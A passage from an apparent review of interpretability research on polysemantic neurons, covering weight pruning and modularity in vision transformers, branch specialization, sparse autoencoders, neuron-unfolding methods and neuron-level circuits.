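In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang made a much broader comparison. The main model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes and gets 83.7% of them right. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, mostly with a method called Wanda, which gives each weight w the score

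|w| × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the input that the weight multiplies, measured on a sample of images. A weight of 0.2 on an input of size 5 scores 1, so it outlasts a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1. Wanda ranks each neuron's incoming weights separately and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero.

Pruning damages a model, so Zhang trained the remaining weights for two more passes through the ImageNet training images. Zhang trained some models on the correct labels and others to reproduce the original model's predictions, which is called distillation.

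The extra training changes a model even without pruning, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy of DeiT-III the same extra training on labels. Any change that also appears in this control can't be due to pruning. The distilled models need no separate control, because the original model already reproduces its own predictions perfectly.

After training on labels, the control was right 81.6% of the time, the model with 70% of its weights removed 80.4%, and the model with 90% removed 61.5%. Zhang compared them at five levels, from single weights to whole decisions:

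| Level | Measure | Original | Unpruned control | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons | Discriminability | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Neurons | Label entropy | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Discriminability | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Class circuits | Share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.2% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
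| Attribution maps | Advantage over random maps | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Only the weights changed as hoped. The modularity gap is the normalised cut of shuffled copies of the weights minus that of the real weights, with each block of neurons divided into 12 groups. Dividing the gap by 12 shows how far the share of connection weight leaving an average group falls below what chance would predict. This figure was about 2 percentage points in the original model, 4.5 after removing 70% of the weights, and 8.6 after removing 90%.

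Much of the increase comes from the positions of the zeros. When the shuffled copies kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the nonzero weights, the gap was 0.33 at 70% and 0.48 at 90%. Filan had found something similar in small fully connected networks, where pruning tended to remove the weights that connected different groups.

The groups also became more uneven in size. Groups with less than 1% of a block's nodes made up 20% of all groups before pruning and about 40% afterwards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from splitting off a few weakly connected neurons, as in some of Filan's networks.

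### What happened to the neurons

To define discriminability, take one random image of a class and one random image of any other class, and let A be the probability that a neuron is more active for the first. Then

discriminability = max(A, 1 − A).

A neuron that doesn't help recognise the class scores 0.5, and one that identifies it perfectly scores 1. A neuron that is always *less* active for the class also scores 1, because low activation identifies the class just as well. For each class, Zhang averaged the scores of the 50 neurons in the last block that most influenced the model's output for that class.

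Label entropy is the same kind of entropy that Ranka and colleagues measured:

H = −Σ P_c ln P_c,

where P_c is the share of the neuron's total activation that comes from images of class c. It is 0 if only one class activates the neuron, 0.69 if two classes do so equally, and 6.91 if all 1,000 do. Half of the images in the test for each class came from that class, so in practice even a neuron that responded equally to every image would score only about 4.

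Discriminability fell from 0.853 to 0.791 in the model with 70% of its weights removed. The extra training alone lowered it further, to 0.773, so compared with this control, pruning made the neurons slightly more specific. But in a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, pruning lowered discriminability.

In the distilled models, which allow a cleaner comparison, the neurons became less specific. With 70% of the weights removed, discriminability was 0.818 and label entropy rose to 3.55. With 90% removed, discriminability was 0.739 and label entropy rose to 3.86. No pruned version of DeiT-III had neurons that were more specific to a class than those of the original. Label entropy improved in DeiT-B, but mostly because of the extra training.

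However, neither measure can detect a polysemantic neuron. A neuron that responded perfectly and equally to ImageNet's tabby cat and sports car classes would have a discriminability of about 0.9995 for tabby cats, because only one in 999 images from the other classes shows a sports car. Its label entropy would also be very low. A neuron for fur would score worse on both measures, although it has a single meaning. The results therefore give little evidence that pruning made neurons specialise by class, and they don't show whether it changed the number of polysemantic neurons.

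The features that sparse autoencoders found also became slightly less specific. This is weaker evidence because the autoencoders reconstructed the pruned models' activations less accurately, and most of the autoencoders' features never activated.

Attribution maps show which pixels matter most to a decision. Zhang tested them by erasing pixels either in order of supposed importance or at random, and comparing how much the model's confidence fell. In the most heavily pruned model, the order hardly mattered, because confidence collapsed whichever pixels were erased first. Zhang also replaced a random tenth of the nodes in each model with their averages. The original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none.

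### Circuits for single classes

A class circuit is a set of nodes that lets the model decide whether a picture shows a particular class, such as American alligators. Zhang looked for these circuits much as Gao and colleagues did in language models, with a trainable switch for each node and a penalty for every node left on. DeiT-III has 74,160 nodes, which include its neurons, attention heads and the outputs of each processing step.

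Zhang's search avoided two of the problems that Drori had found in language models. First, a circuit had to match the model's own decisions rather than the correct labels. When Zhang instead trained circuits to identify pictures of an unrelated class as the target class, they reached 92.9% accuracy, even though the model does not follow this rule. Second, Zhang prevented the normalisation step from amplifying a circuit's activations more than it does in the full model.

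Circuits are comparable only if they match their models equally well. Simple agreement is misleading here, because a badly damaged model rarely predicts the class, so even a useless circuit often agrees with it. Zhang used Cohen's κ, which corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a circuit agrees with the model on 90% of images, κ is 0.8 when chance alone would give 50% agreement, and 0.5 when chance would give 80%.

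At equal κ, the average circuit in the original model contained 15.0% of the nodes (about 11,100). In the four models pruned with Wanda, the average circuit was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger (about 420 to 620 more nodes). Pruning also did not make the circuits more separate from one another. In the original model, 2.66% of all nodes belonged to the circuits of at least 90% of the classes, and this shared core grew slightly after pruning.

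The circuits look simpler after pruning if we count their weights instead of their nodes. In the original model, circuits contained 22.8% of all weights. In the model with 90% of its weights removed, they contained 24.9% of the remaining weights, or about 2.5% of the original number. Pruning therefore left the circuits with about a ninth as many weights, but they had more nodes than before and made up a larger share of the remaining weights.

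The evidence that pruned circuits are larger is weaker than the evidence that they aren't clearly smaller. Without the limit on normalisation, circuits in the pruned models looked slightly smaller than those in the original, though the difference was within the margin of error. The size difference also depended on the order of the training images. On 20 classes, the circuits of one model with 90% of its weights removed were 1.5 points larger than the original's when the images came in random order, and 6.1 points larger when all the pictures of the class came first.

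Such comparisons would mean little unless the model used the circuits to recognise classes. Zhang tested this by pruning 70% of the weights without retraining, which cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights that connect nodes of the original model's alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%.

Across 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit, which held 3.6% of the weights in the model's blocks, undid 93% of the damage, measured by the drop in the correct class's log probability. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. In the strictest version, Zhang restored equal numbers of weights inside and outside the circuit, from the same layers and with similar pruning scores. Restoring those inside undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for those outside.

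This is strong evidence that the circuits contain what each class depends on, stronger than most circuit studies provide, but it covers only circuits from the original model. The same search found the circuits in the pruned models, but no comparable test confirms them.

### Rewarding separate groups

Pruning removes weights that contribute little, whether or not they connect different groups. A more direct approach is to reward separation during training. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha and colleagues assigned the neurons of a layer to four groups of equal size. They defined clusterability as

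C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

and trained the network to minimise

classification loss − λC.

A layer whose squared weights add up to 9 inside the groups and 1 between them has C = 0.9. C is a ratio, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes neither C nor the reward.

They tried this on small networks for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. To see what each group did, they ran the network with only that group switched on, and then with only that group switched off. In the CIFAR-10 network, one group was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Another mainly recognised ships but also helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have pointed fronts. The groups seem to specialise in the way interpretability researchers want, but groups in a network trained without the reward specialised just as much.

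The grouped network had smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues removed connections one after another for as long as the network could still recognise a given class, then counted the remaining weights. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more weights on average than the grouped network's.

The missing connections between groups can't account for this directly, because the grouped layer has only 4,096 of the network's 271,424 weights. One possible explanation is that each class needs fewer of the 64 neurons that feed into this layer, and leaving one out of a circuit also removes its 4,096 incoming weights. If so, grouping reduces the number of nodes in a circuit as well as the number of weights, which pruning did not do in DeiT-III.

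Filan rewarded separation through the eigenvalues used in spectral clustering. If a network divides almost cleanly into k groups, the k smallest eigenvalues of the table L = I − D⁻¹A are close to 0, so Filan added the second, third and fourth smallest to the loss. To lower an eigenvalue, training has to know how each entry of the table affects it. For a symmetric version of L with the same eigenvalues, the answer is

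∂λ/∂L_ij = u_i u_j,

where u is the eigenvector that belongs to the eigenvalue λ. A stronger connection between neurons i and j makes L_ij more negative. Leaving aside its effect on the neurons' totals, this lowers λ if u_i and u_j have the same sign, which roughly means that the two neurons are in the same group, and raises λ if the signs differ. Training therefore strengthens connections inside groups and weakens those between them.

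Computing eigenvalues takes too long for large networks, so Filan used networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels:

| Training | Normalised cut | Cut of shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| With eigenvalue penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| With pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| With both | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

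The penalty lowered the cut both with and without pruning. Without pruning, the shuffled copies had a lower cut than the trained networks, so the penalty had apparently changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement. With pruning, the trained networks were more clustered than their shuffled copies, and the average share of connection weight leaving a group fell from 59% to 46%. The error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, though Filan describes the loss of accuracy as small.

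A cheaper method acts only once, before training. Filan gave each neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplied every starting weight between differently tagged neurons by 0.6, and multiplied every weight between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About a tenth of all connections join neurons with the same tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same:

0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.

Training then continued as usual. Fully connected networks ended up more clustered, with no loss of accuracy. Convolutional networks, which received a milder version of the method, hardly changed. This is a significant limitation for vision, where research on polysemantic neurons has focused on convolutional networks. Filan's tests of what clusters do covered only networks that weren't trained to be modular, so it isn't known whether the groups produced by either method have separate functions.

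### Branches in the architecture

The strictest way to separate groups of neurons is to leave out the connections between them. Some image networks do this for a few layers at a time by processing the same input in parallel branches and then combining the outputs. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that related neurons often gather in the same branch, even though the network isn't trained to group them.

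The earliest example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its designers split the first two layers into two branches to train the network on two graphics processors. In the first layer, one branch came to detect black-and-white edges and the other to detect colours. Voss and colleagues found the same specialization when they retrained AlexNet, gave other architectures two branches, or used a different set of photographs.

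InceptionV1 has nine blocks with four branches each. In layer 3b, the branch that applies five-by-five grids of weights contains 96 of the 480 neurons, or one fifth, yet it has all 30 of the layer's curve-related neurons. If neurons fell into branches at random, the probability of this would be about

(1/5)³⁰ ≈ 10⁻²¹.

In the layer before it, the corresponding branch has 32 of 256 neurons, including all nine that distinguish colour from black and white.

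Voss and colleagues argue that grid size alone does not explain what each branch specialises in, although a larger grid may suit curves better. The two layers are adjacent and contain similar features, so if grid size were the only cause, the five-by-five branches in both layers should specialise in the same things. Instead, one specialises in colour and the other in curves.

They suggest a feedback loop instead, in which the early part of a branch learns features that its later part can use, and the later part learns features that it can build from those. A small initial difference between branches could then grow. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, also found that branches specialized in generative networks, splitting pictures of animals into fur, whiskers and spots.

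Branches may only make an existing division easier to see. The first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1 have no branches, but when Voss and colleagues analysed the strengths of the connections between these layers, the main pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones.

Specialised branches do not prevent polysemantic neurons. The best evidence is InceptionV1, where the polysemantic unit 4e:55 is in a branched layer. Branches stay separate only until the end of a block, where their outputs are combined, so a neuron in the next layer can receive "cat" from one branch and "car" from another.

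Branches also separate features less completely than they separate neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features across all of layer 3b. No feature lay entirely within the five-by-five branch. The most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight there, and many were spread over several branches. Gorton had originally analysed the branches separately, expecting each feature to stay in one, but later reported much more superposition across branches than expected.

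Even in a specialised branch, where similar features are grouped together, one neuron can represent several of them. The curve branch of layer 3b includes a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split this neuron mainly into three features: two ordinary curve detectors and one that still responded to both orientations.

Later layers show the same partial separation. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examined layers 4a to 4e. The five-by-five branches of 4b and 4c favoured animals in particular poses or positions, and those of 4d and 4e favoured particular species. But features for animal parts in 4d mostly had only 40% to 60% of their weight in the five-by-five branch. The study relies largely on selected examples, so it gives better evidence that branches specialise than of how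 strongly they do.

### Why language models gave a different result

Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in sparse language models, but pruning DeiT-III did not reduce the number of nodes in its circuits. The most obvious difference is when the weights became sparse. Zhang hypothesises that the language models could organise their computation around the limit because training began to reduce the number of nonzero weights early on, whereas pruning removed weights from a computation that dense training had already organised.

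The cat-and-car neuron shows why this is plausible. Suppose the neuron has 20 inputs of similar size, with weights of 1 for "cat" and "car" and 0.05 for each of the other 18. Removing the smallest 90% of its weights leaves only the two that make it polysemantic. Pruning keeps the strongest inputs whether or not they are related.

The models also differ greatly in sparsity. Each neuron in DeiT-III has 768 inputs, and about 77 remain after the heaviest pruning. The sparsest language models kept about 1 weight in 1,000, which leaves most neurons with a handful of connections. Pruning can't easily go that far, since DeiT-III had already lost more than 20 points of accuracy at 90% sparsity. Perhaps circuits become simpler only at levels of sparsity that require training the network to be sparse.

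Different ways of counting explain part of the gap. The figure of 16 refers to connections, and by a similar count pruning made circuits in DeiT-III up to nine times smaller. But Drori counted nodes and still found that sparse language models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, so the counting method can't explain all of it.

The tasks are hard to compare as well. Choosing the right quotation mark took 12 nodes, whereas recognising an alligator took thousands. An alligator can appear at any angle, in water or on land, and the model has to distinguish it from 999 other classes, some of them similar reptiles. The circuit sizes depend on the search, since doubling the penalty per node roughly halved the size of the circuits in DeiT-III. But if recognising an object requires many features, no weight constraint will reduce its circuit to a dozen nodes. A simpler visual task, such as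 detecting a curve, would be a fairer comparison with choosing a quotation mark.

The sparse language models also had limits on their activations, but DeiT-III did not. The results of *Sparse Transformer* suggest such limits may account for some of the benefit.

Training a vision model with sparse weights from the start would separate these explanations. Zhang proposes this test for DeiT-III's architecture and lists it as untested in the study. Frankle and Bau's experiment comes closest, because the lottery ticket method retrains a network that is already sparse. However, the method used an earlier round of dense training to choose which weights to keep, and the experiment did not count polysemantic units.

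A proper test would need a dense model of similar accuracy for comparison, as well as versions with and without a limit on activations. Otherwise, a drop in the number of polysemantic neurons could not be attributed to the weights.

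## Is it better to prevent mixed neurons or to separate their meanings afterwards?

Prevention must happen during training, so it can't help with vision models already in use. Separating a neuron's meanings afterwards works on trained networks and can leave their accuracy unchanged. Prevention would still be preferable if it barely reduced performance, because it makes the network itself simpler, whereas separation adds new parts or a second network. In toy models prevention did not reduce performance, but there are good reasons to doubt that this holds for real ones.

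### Prevention at no cost in toy models

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks to recover 512 features from a list of only 64 numbers. Each feature was present in one example out of 64, so an average example contained eight. The network had a single layer of ReLU neurons, and the researchers could choose how many. They presented each feature alone and gave every neuron the score

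r = (activation for its strongest feature) / (sum of its activations for all features).

A neuron that responds equally to cats and cars has a score of 0.5. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if its score was above 0.999.

With 1,024 neurons, networks trained with different step sizes reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network trained with the largest steps, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases.

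A negative bias probably helps by removing interference. In a space with 64 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.125. A neuron whose weights point in the "cat" direction therefore receives an input of 1 from a cat but only about ±0.125 from any other feature. A bias of −0.3 leaves an activation of 0.7 for the cat and zero for any other feature that appears alone.

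Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with all biases close to −1. No neuron activates at that level, so the network can't learn. They added a small penalty that slowly moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire, then switched it off for the second half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every step size, and their loss was slightly lower than before. An L1 penalty on activations, at its best setting, produced about as many monosemantic neurons but did not lower the loss any further.

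This method changes only where training starts and does not constrain the final weights. Its success, like the work on accidental collisions, suggests that some polysemantic neurons are avoidable. Compared with standard networks, the more monosemantic networks did equally well with 16 to 128 neurons, slightly worse with 256 to 512, and slightly better with more than 512. When an average example contained about 128 features instead of eight, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. Each of the standard networks also kept about 65 neurons that responded to most of the features.

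Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons but needed more computation. To reduce this computation, Jermyn and colleagues tried sparse weights, choosing the connections at random before training. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. But random connections are a crude constraint, and Gao and colleagues later trained sparse language models that learned which connections to keep.

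### Why a mixed neuron can lower the loss

A year later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) concluded that changes to a language model's architecture could not make it fully monosemantic. The group, which worked at the AI company Anthropic and included Jermyn and Schiefer, had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

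They explain the result with a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The network has to predict which of four equally common words comes next, and each word follows its own feature, A, B, C or D. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to give the other three a probability of 1/3 each. If it fires for both A and B, the network always has two candidates left, with a probability of 1/2 each. Language models are trained on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The average losses are

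- neuron fires for A only: ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82
- neuron fires for A or B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The mixed neuron is better, even though there is no superposition. With squared errors, the two options would tie at 0.5. Jermyn and colleagues' toy models used squared errors, which may be why monosemantic neurons did not increase their loss. Image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, so the objection probably applies to them too.

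The argument depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, one each for A, B and C, the network could recognise D when none of them activated. The loss would be zero, and every neuron would have one meaning. But real layers probably have far more features to represent than neurons.

*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier that has the same problem despite a strict weight constraint. Every weight in its last layer is either 0 or 1, and each class normally has at most five weights of 1. A class's score is therefore the sum of a few features, which prevents superposition in that layer. But there are fewer features than classes, so classes have to share them. When the training images included both birds and cars, some features came to respond to both. The constraint doesn't prevent this because it only limits how the last layer uses the features.

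The sparse language models of Gao and colleagues have since come closer to one meaning per neuron, but they still contained some mixed neurons and required a great deal of computation.

### Do networks need neurons with one meaning?

Some researchers have questioned whether easily labelled neurons matter to a network. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. Neurons that were active for only one class, such as cats, were no more important than neurons with confusing responses. Cat neurons could still be useful for recognising cats. If there are 1,000 equally common classes, a neuron that fires only for cats affects 0.1% of the pictures, so deleting it would hardly change overall accuracy even if the network then misclassified every cat.

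In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos tested the effect of class selectivity, a neuron's preference for one class of image, by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised it (Meta AI, 2020). Reducing selectivity had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it, while increasing selectivity clearly lowered accuracy. Networks with less selective neurons were also more robust to blur and noise, but were easier to fool with deliberately manipulated images.

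These results would be bad news for prevention if class selectivity were the same as monosemanticity, but it isn't. A common index of selectivity is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its strongest class and μ_rest its average for all the others. With 1,000 classes, a neuron that responds equally to tabby cats and sports cars scores 0.998. A fur detector that responds equally to 200 kinds of animal scores only 0.67, and a curve detector scores close to 0 because curves appear in every class. A reward for selectivity therefore works against fur and curve detectors, which have a single meaning and help to recognise many classes. This alone could explain the loss of accuracy.

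Two papers from 2024 disagree about whether training should encourage or inhibit monosemantic neurons. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models perform well partly because they have fewer of them. They found that switching off a neuron for French text harmed a small language model more than a large one. To find such neurons during training, they measured how far an activation z is from the neuron's average z̄, relative to its variance S²:

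φ = (z − z̄)² / S².

When φ was high, they replaced the activation with the average and reversed the direction in which training would change it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 7 for a cat and an average of 1. The later layers then receive only 1, so training would increase this number. The reversal instead lowers the neuron's real activation from 7 towards 6.

The gains were small. The language model BERT's average score on a set of language tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2. Three vision transformers of increasing size gained 0.2, 0.2 and 0 percentage points on ImageNet. Two simpler versions of the method, without the reversal, helped the two smaller transformers almost as much. But Wang and colleagues found that these simpler versions made the largest transformer's neurons slightly *more* monosemantic. A reduction in monosemantic neurons is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

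The measure φ is also a poor guide to meaning. Like kurtosis, it is high for a neuron that rarely fires, whether or not the pictures that activate the neuron have anything in common.

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) disputed the hypothesis. The researchers estimated monosemanticity from neurons' weights and biases and found no consistent relationship with the size of a language model. The two larger versions of GPT-2 they tested scored higher than a medium one, but GPT-Neo, which is larger still, scored lower than all three. Within a single model, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised estimated monosemanticity in the earlier layers. Adding a penalty on correlated activations improved the results of this training.

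Like an orthogonality constraint, that penalty can't favour features that line up with neurons. Neither paper directly counted neurons with one meaning. Dravid and colleagues have since counted them in vision models, and their results suggest that larger models have a smaller share of them. But this doesn't show that removing these neurons would improve a model.

### Rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder

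After giving up on prevention, Bricken and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders, which leave the original network alone. A sparse autoencoder takes the list x of a layer's activations and computes a list of feature activations, usually a longer one:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).

It then rebuilds the original list as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

W is a table of weights, b and c are lists of biases, and each d is a direction of length 1 in the space of the layer's activations. Training minimises

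|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately with as little total feature activation as possible. It trains on squared errors, which avoids the advantage that cross-entropy gives to mixed neurons.

In the network that stores cats, cars and clocks in two neurons, the hidden activations are (1, 1) for a cat, (1, 0) for a car and (0, 1) for a clock. An autoencoder with two features could copy the two neurons, but a cat would then activate both features, for a total activation of 2. If a third feature points along (1, 1), a cat needs only that one, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours using the third feature, and each feature then has one meaning.

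Pach and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the image side of CLIP. The autoencoders' best features had monosemanticity scores between 0.57 and 1.00, compared with about 0.01 for the original neurons. Even when an autoencoder had only as many features as the layer had neurons, about 90% of its features scored higher than the original neurons.

Part of this gap comes from the score's rescaling, which puts CLIP's own neurons at a disadvantage. An autoencoder's features don't have this problem because they are exactly zero for most images. A feature that fires for only a few nearly identical images can also get a perfect score without being very useful.

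Sparser autoencoders had more specific features but lost more information. With about one active feature per image, the autoencoder captured 31% of the variation in CLIP's activations. With 20 it captured 67%, and with 50 it captured 75%.

Pach and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what a model does. LLaVA, the model that answers questions about pictures, receives its images through CLIP. They inserted an autoencoder between the two and set the activation of one feature by hand. When they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem, raising the activation of a "pencil" feature made the poem more and more about pencils. In another test, LLaVA described a picture of a cutting board with knives and strawberries. Setting a "knife" feature to a negative value removed the knives from the description but left the strawberries.

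In a larger test, the researchers set one of 1,000 features to a high value while LLaVA described a white image in one word. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the word was to the images that most activate that feature. The average similarity was 0.212 without the intervention and 0.259 with it. For comparison, ImageNet pictures have an average similarity of 0.283 to the name of their own class and 0.185 to a random class name. The increase is about half the gap between those two averages, which is good evidence that many of the features have the effect their top images suggest.

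### Unfolding a neuron

Another way to separate meanings is to *unfold* a neuron, replacing it with one copy for each group of inputs that activates it. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) looked for such groups in image classifiers. They took the 100 images that most activated a neuron, estimated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to that activation, and clustered the images by these contributions. This split a ResNet-50 neuron that responded to both lipstick and wild boars into one part for each. Clustering by contribution worked better than clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer, since those reflect everything in the picture. However, the method doesn't change the network, so the separate parts exist only in the analysis.

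In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) split mixed neurons into separate parts within the network itself. One neuron in ResNet-50 responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They made a copy for each concept and removed from it the connections that mattered mainly for the other concept. Connections that belonged to neither concept now counted twice, so a third copy subtracted them once. Across all the neurons they split, the copy for the concept in the picture had an average activation of 114% or 125% of the original neuron's, and the other copy had −9% or −21%. The method needs class labels to find the concepts.

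*DUNE* finds the groups without labels and divides each weight among the copies. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for whiskers, 1 for wheels and 0.5 for round shapes, and a bias of −0.4. Both a cat's eyes and a car's headlights activate the round-shape detector at 0.8. The three inputs then contribute 1, 0 and 0.4 for a cat, and 0, 1 and 0.4 for a car, which is different enough to form two clusters. The whisker weight goes to one copy and the wheel weight to the other. Each copy also gets half of the remaining weight and half of the bias:

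cat copy = whiskers + 0.25 × round shapes − 0.2

car copy = wheels + 0.25 × round shapes − 0.2

| Picture contains | Cat copy | Car copy | Sum | Sum after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| None of the three inputs | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The last column is exactly what the original neuron computes. An engineer can remove the car copy and keep the cat copy. In the network for cats, cars and clocks, unfolding makes it possible to remove recognition of cars alone, which removing one direction from the hidden layer could not do. Neuron 1 computes ReLU(cat + car − clock). Removing its connection from "car" keeps both hidden neurons at zero for a car, so the network gives no answer for cars but still recognises cats and clocks.

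This works because the cat and car signals reach the neuron through separate inputs, as they do in InceptionV1 when the car signal leaves layer 4c. If the previous layer already mixes them, their contributions overlap and the copies may stay mixed.

Unfolding also can't distinguish related groups of inputs from unrelated ones. It might split a detector of dog heads into left-facing and right-facing copies, or separate photographs of spiders from the word "spider". This does less harm than the same mistake in a weight constraint, because the constraint would remove a useful detector, whereas the copies still add up to the original neuron.

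*DUNE* compares its copies with sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, an image model. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and matching pursuit are three ways of deciding which features an autoencoder keeps active:

| Method | Similarity of top images | How well one concept predicts activation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 50.6 | 30.0 | 82.1% |
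| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The autoencoders with more specific features lowered accuracy, while the copies could not, because their sum is exact. AI judges that looked at the top images ranked DUNE second, behind an older method that lowered accuracy to 78.3%.

The copies also have drawbacks. Most are slightly active, in one direction or the other, for most images. Several neurons may each have a copy for the same concept. The copies merge again before the next layer, so they separate a neuron's incoming connections but not its outgoing ones, and dividing a network into modules requires separating both.

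Norrenbrock and colleagues separated the outgoing connections too. They split each feature of their classifier by clustering the patterns of active neurons behind it, then connected each class only to the relevant part. On the mixture of birds and cars, this separated the two perfectly. They measured the benefit with prediction sets, which are lists of possible classes long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. On ImageNet, with that rate set to 88%, the lists were a third shorter after the split. A picture no longer raised the scores of classes that shared only a mixed feature with the right one.

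### What an autoencoder leaves out

An autoencoder describes a layer's activations but not the weights that connect its features to the next layer. In the network for cats, cars and clocks, the "cat" output adds the two hidden activations and subtracts 1. If the cat, car and clock features are written as (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), their weights to this output are 2, 1 and 1. The car feature is connected to the "cat" output even though a car alone never activates it. With thousands of overlapping features, there could be many such connections, and a researcher would have to work out which ones matter. One advantage of training with sparse weights is that it avoids these connections.

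An autoencoder may also impose its own categories, which depend partly on the size the researcher chose. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) discusses feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. A "dog" feature might become separate features for poodles, beagles and other breeds.

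The sparsity penalty also discourages hierarchies of features. The penalty is higher when a poodle activates both "dog" and "poodle" than when it activates only "poodle", so the "dog" feature may stop responding to poodles. It then represents all dogs except poodles, a category the network itself may never use. Arora and colleagues argue that these effects can make even an autoencoder's features polysemantic.

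Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks consist of features or features are only a convenient description. But they found similar features in different models, which suggests that the features are more than a product of one autoencoder.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Mixed neurons may be less of an obstacle to tracing circuits than researchers have assumed. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that circuits of about 100 ordinary neurons could control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than autoencoder features because they used a layer's outputs, which mix the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap.

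Arora and colleagues also studied how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital. A single neuron can therefore matter a lot for a particular task, even if deleting it would barely change a model's overall accuracy.

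A neuron with several meanings can still have a clear role in such a circuit if the task involves only one of them. For example, a neuron that responds to both Texas and computer code would look like a Texas neuron when the model answers questions about state capitals. That may be enough to trace a circuit, but not to divide a network into modules, because removing the neuron would also affect how the model handles code.

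Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Image classifiers may be even harder to interpret, since the class circuits in *Sparse but Not Simpler* had thousands of nodes, although those circuits were found with a different search method.
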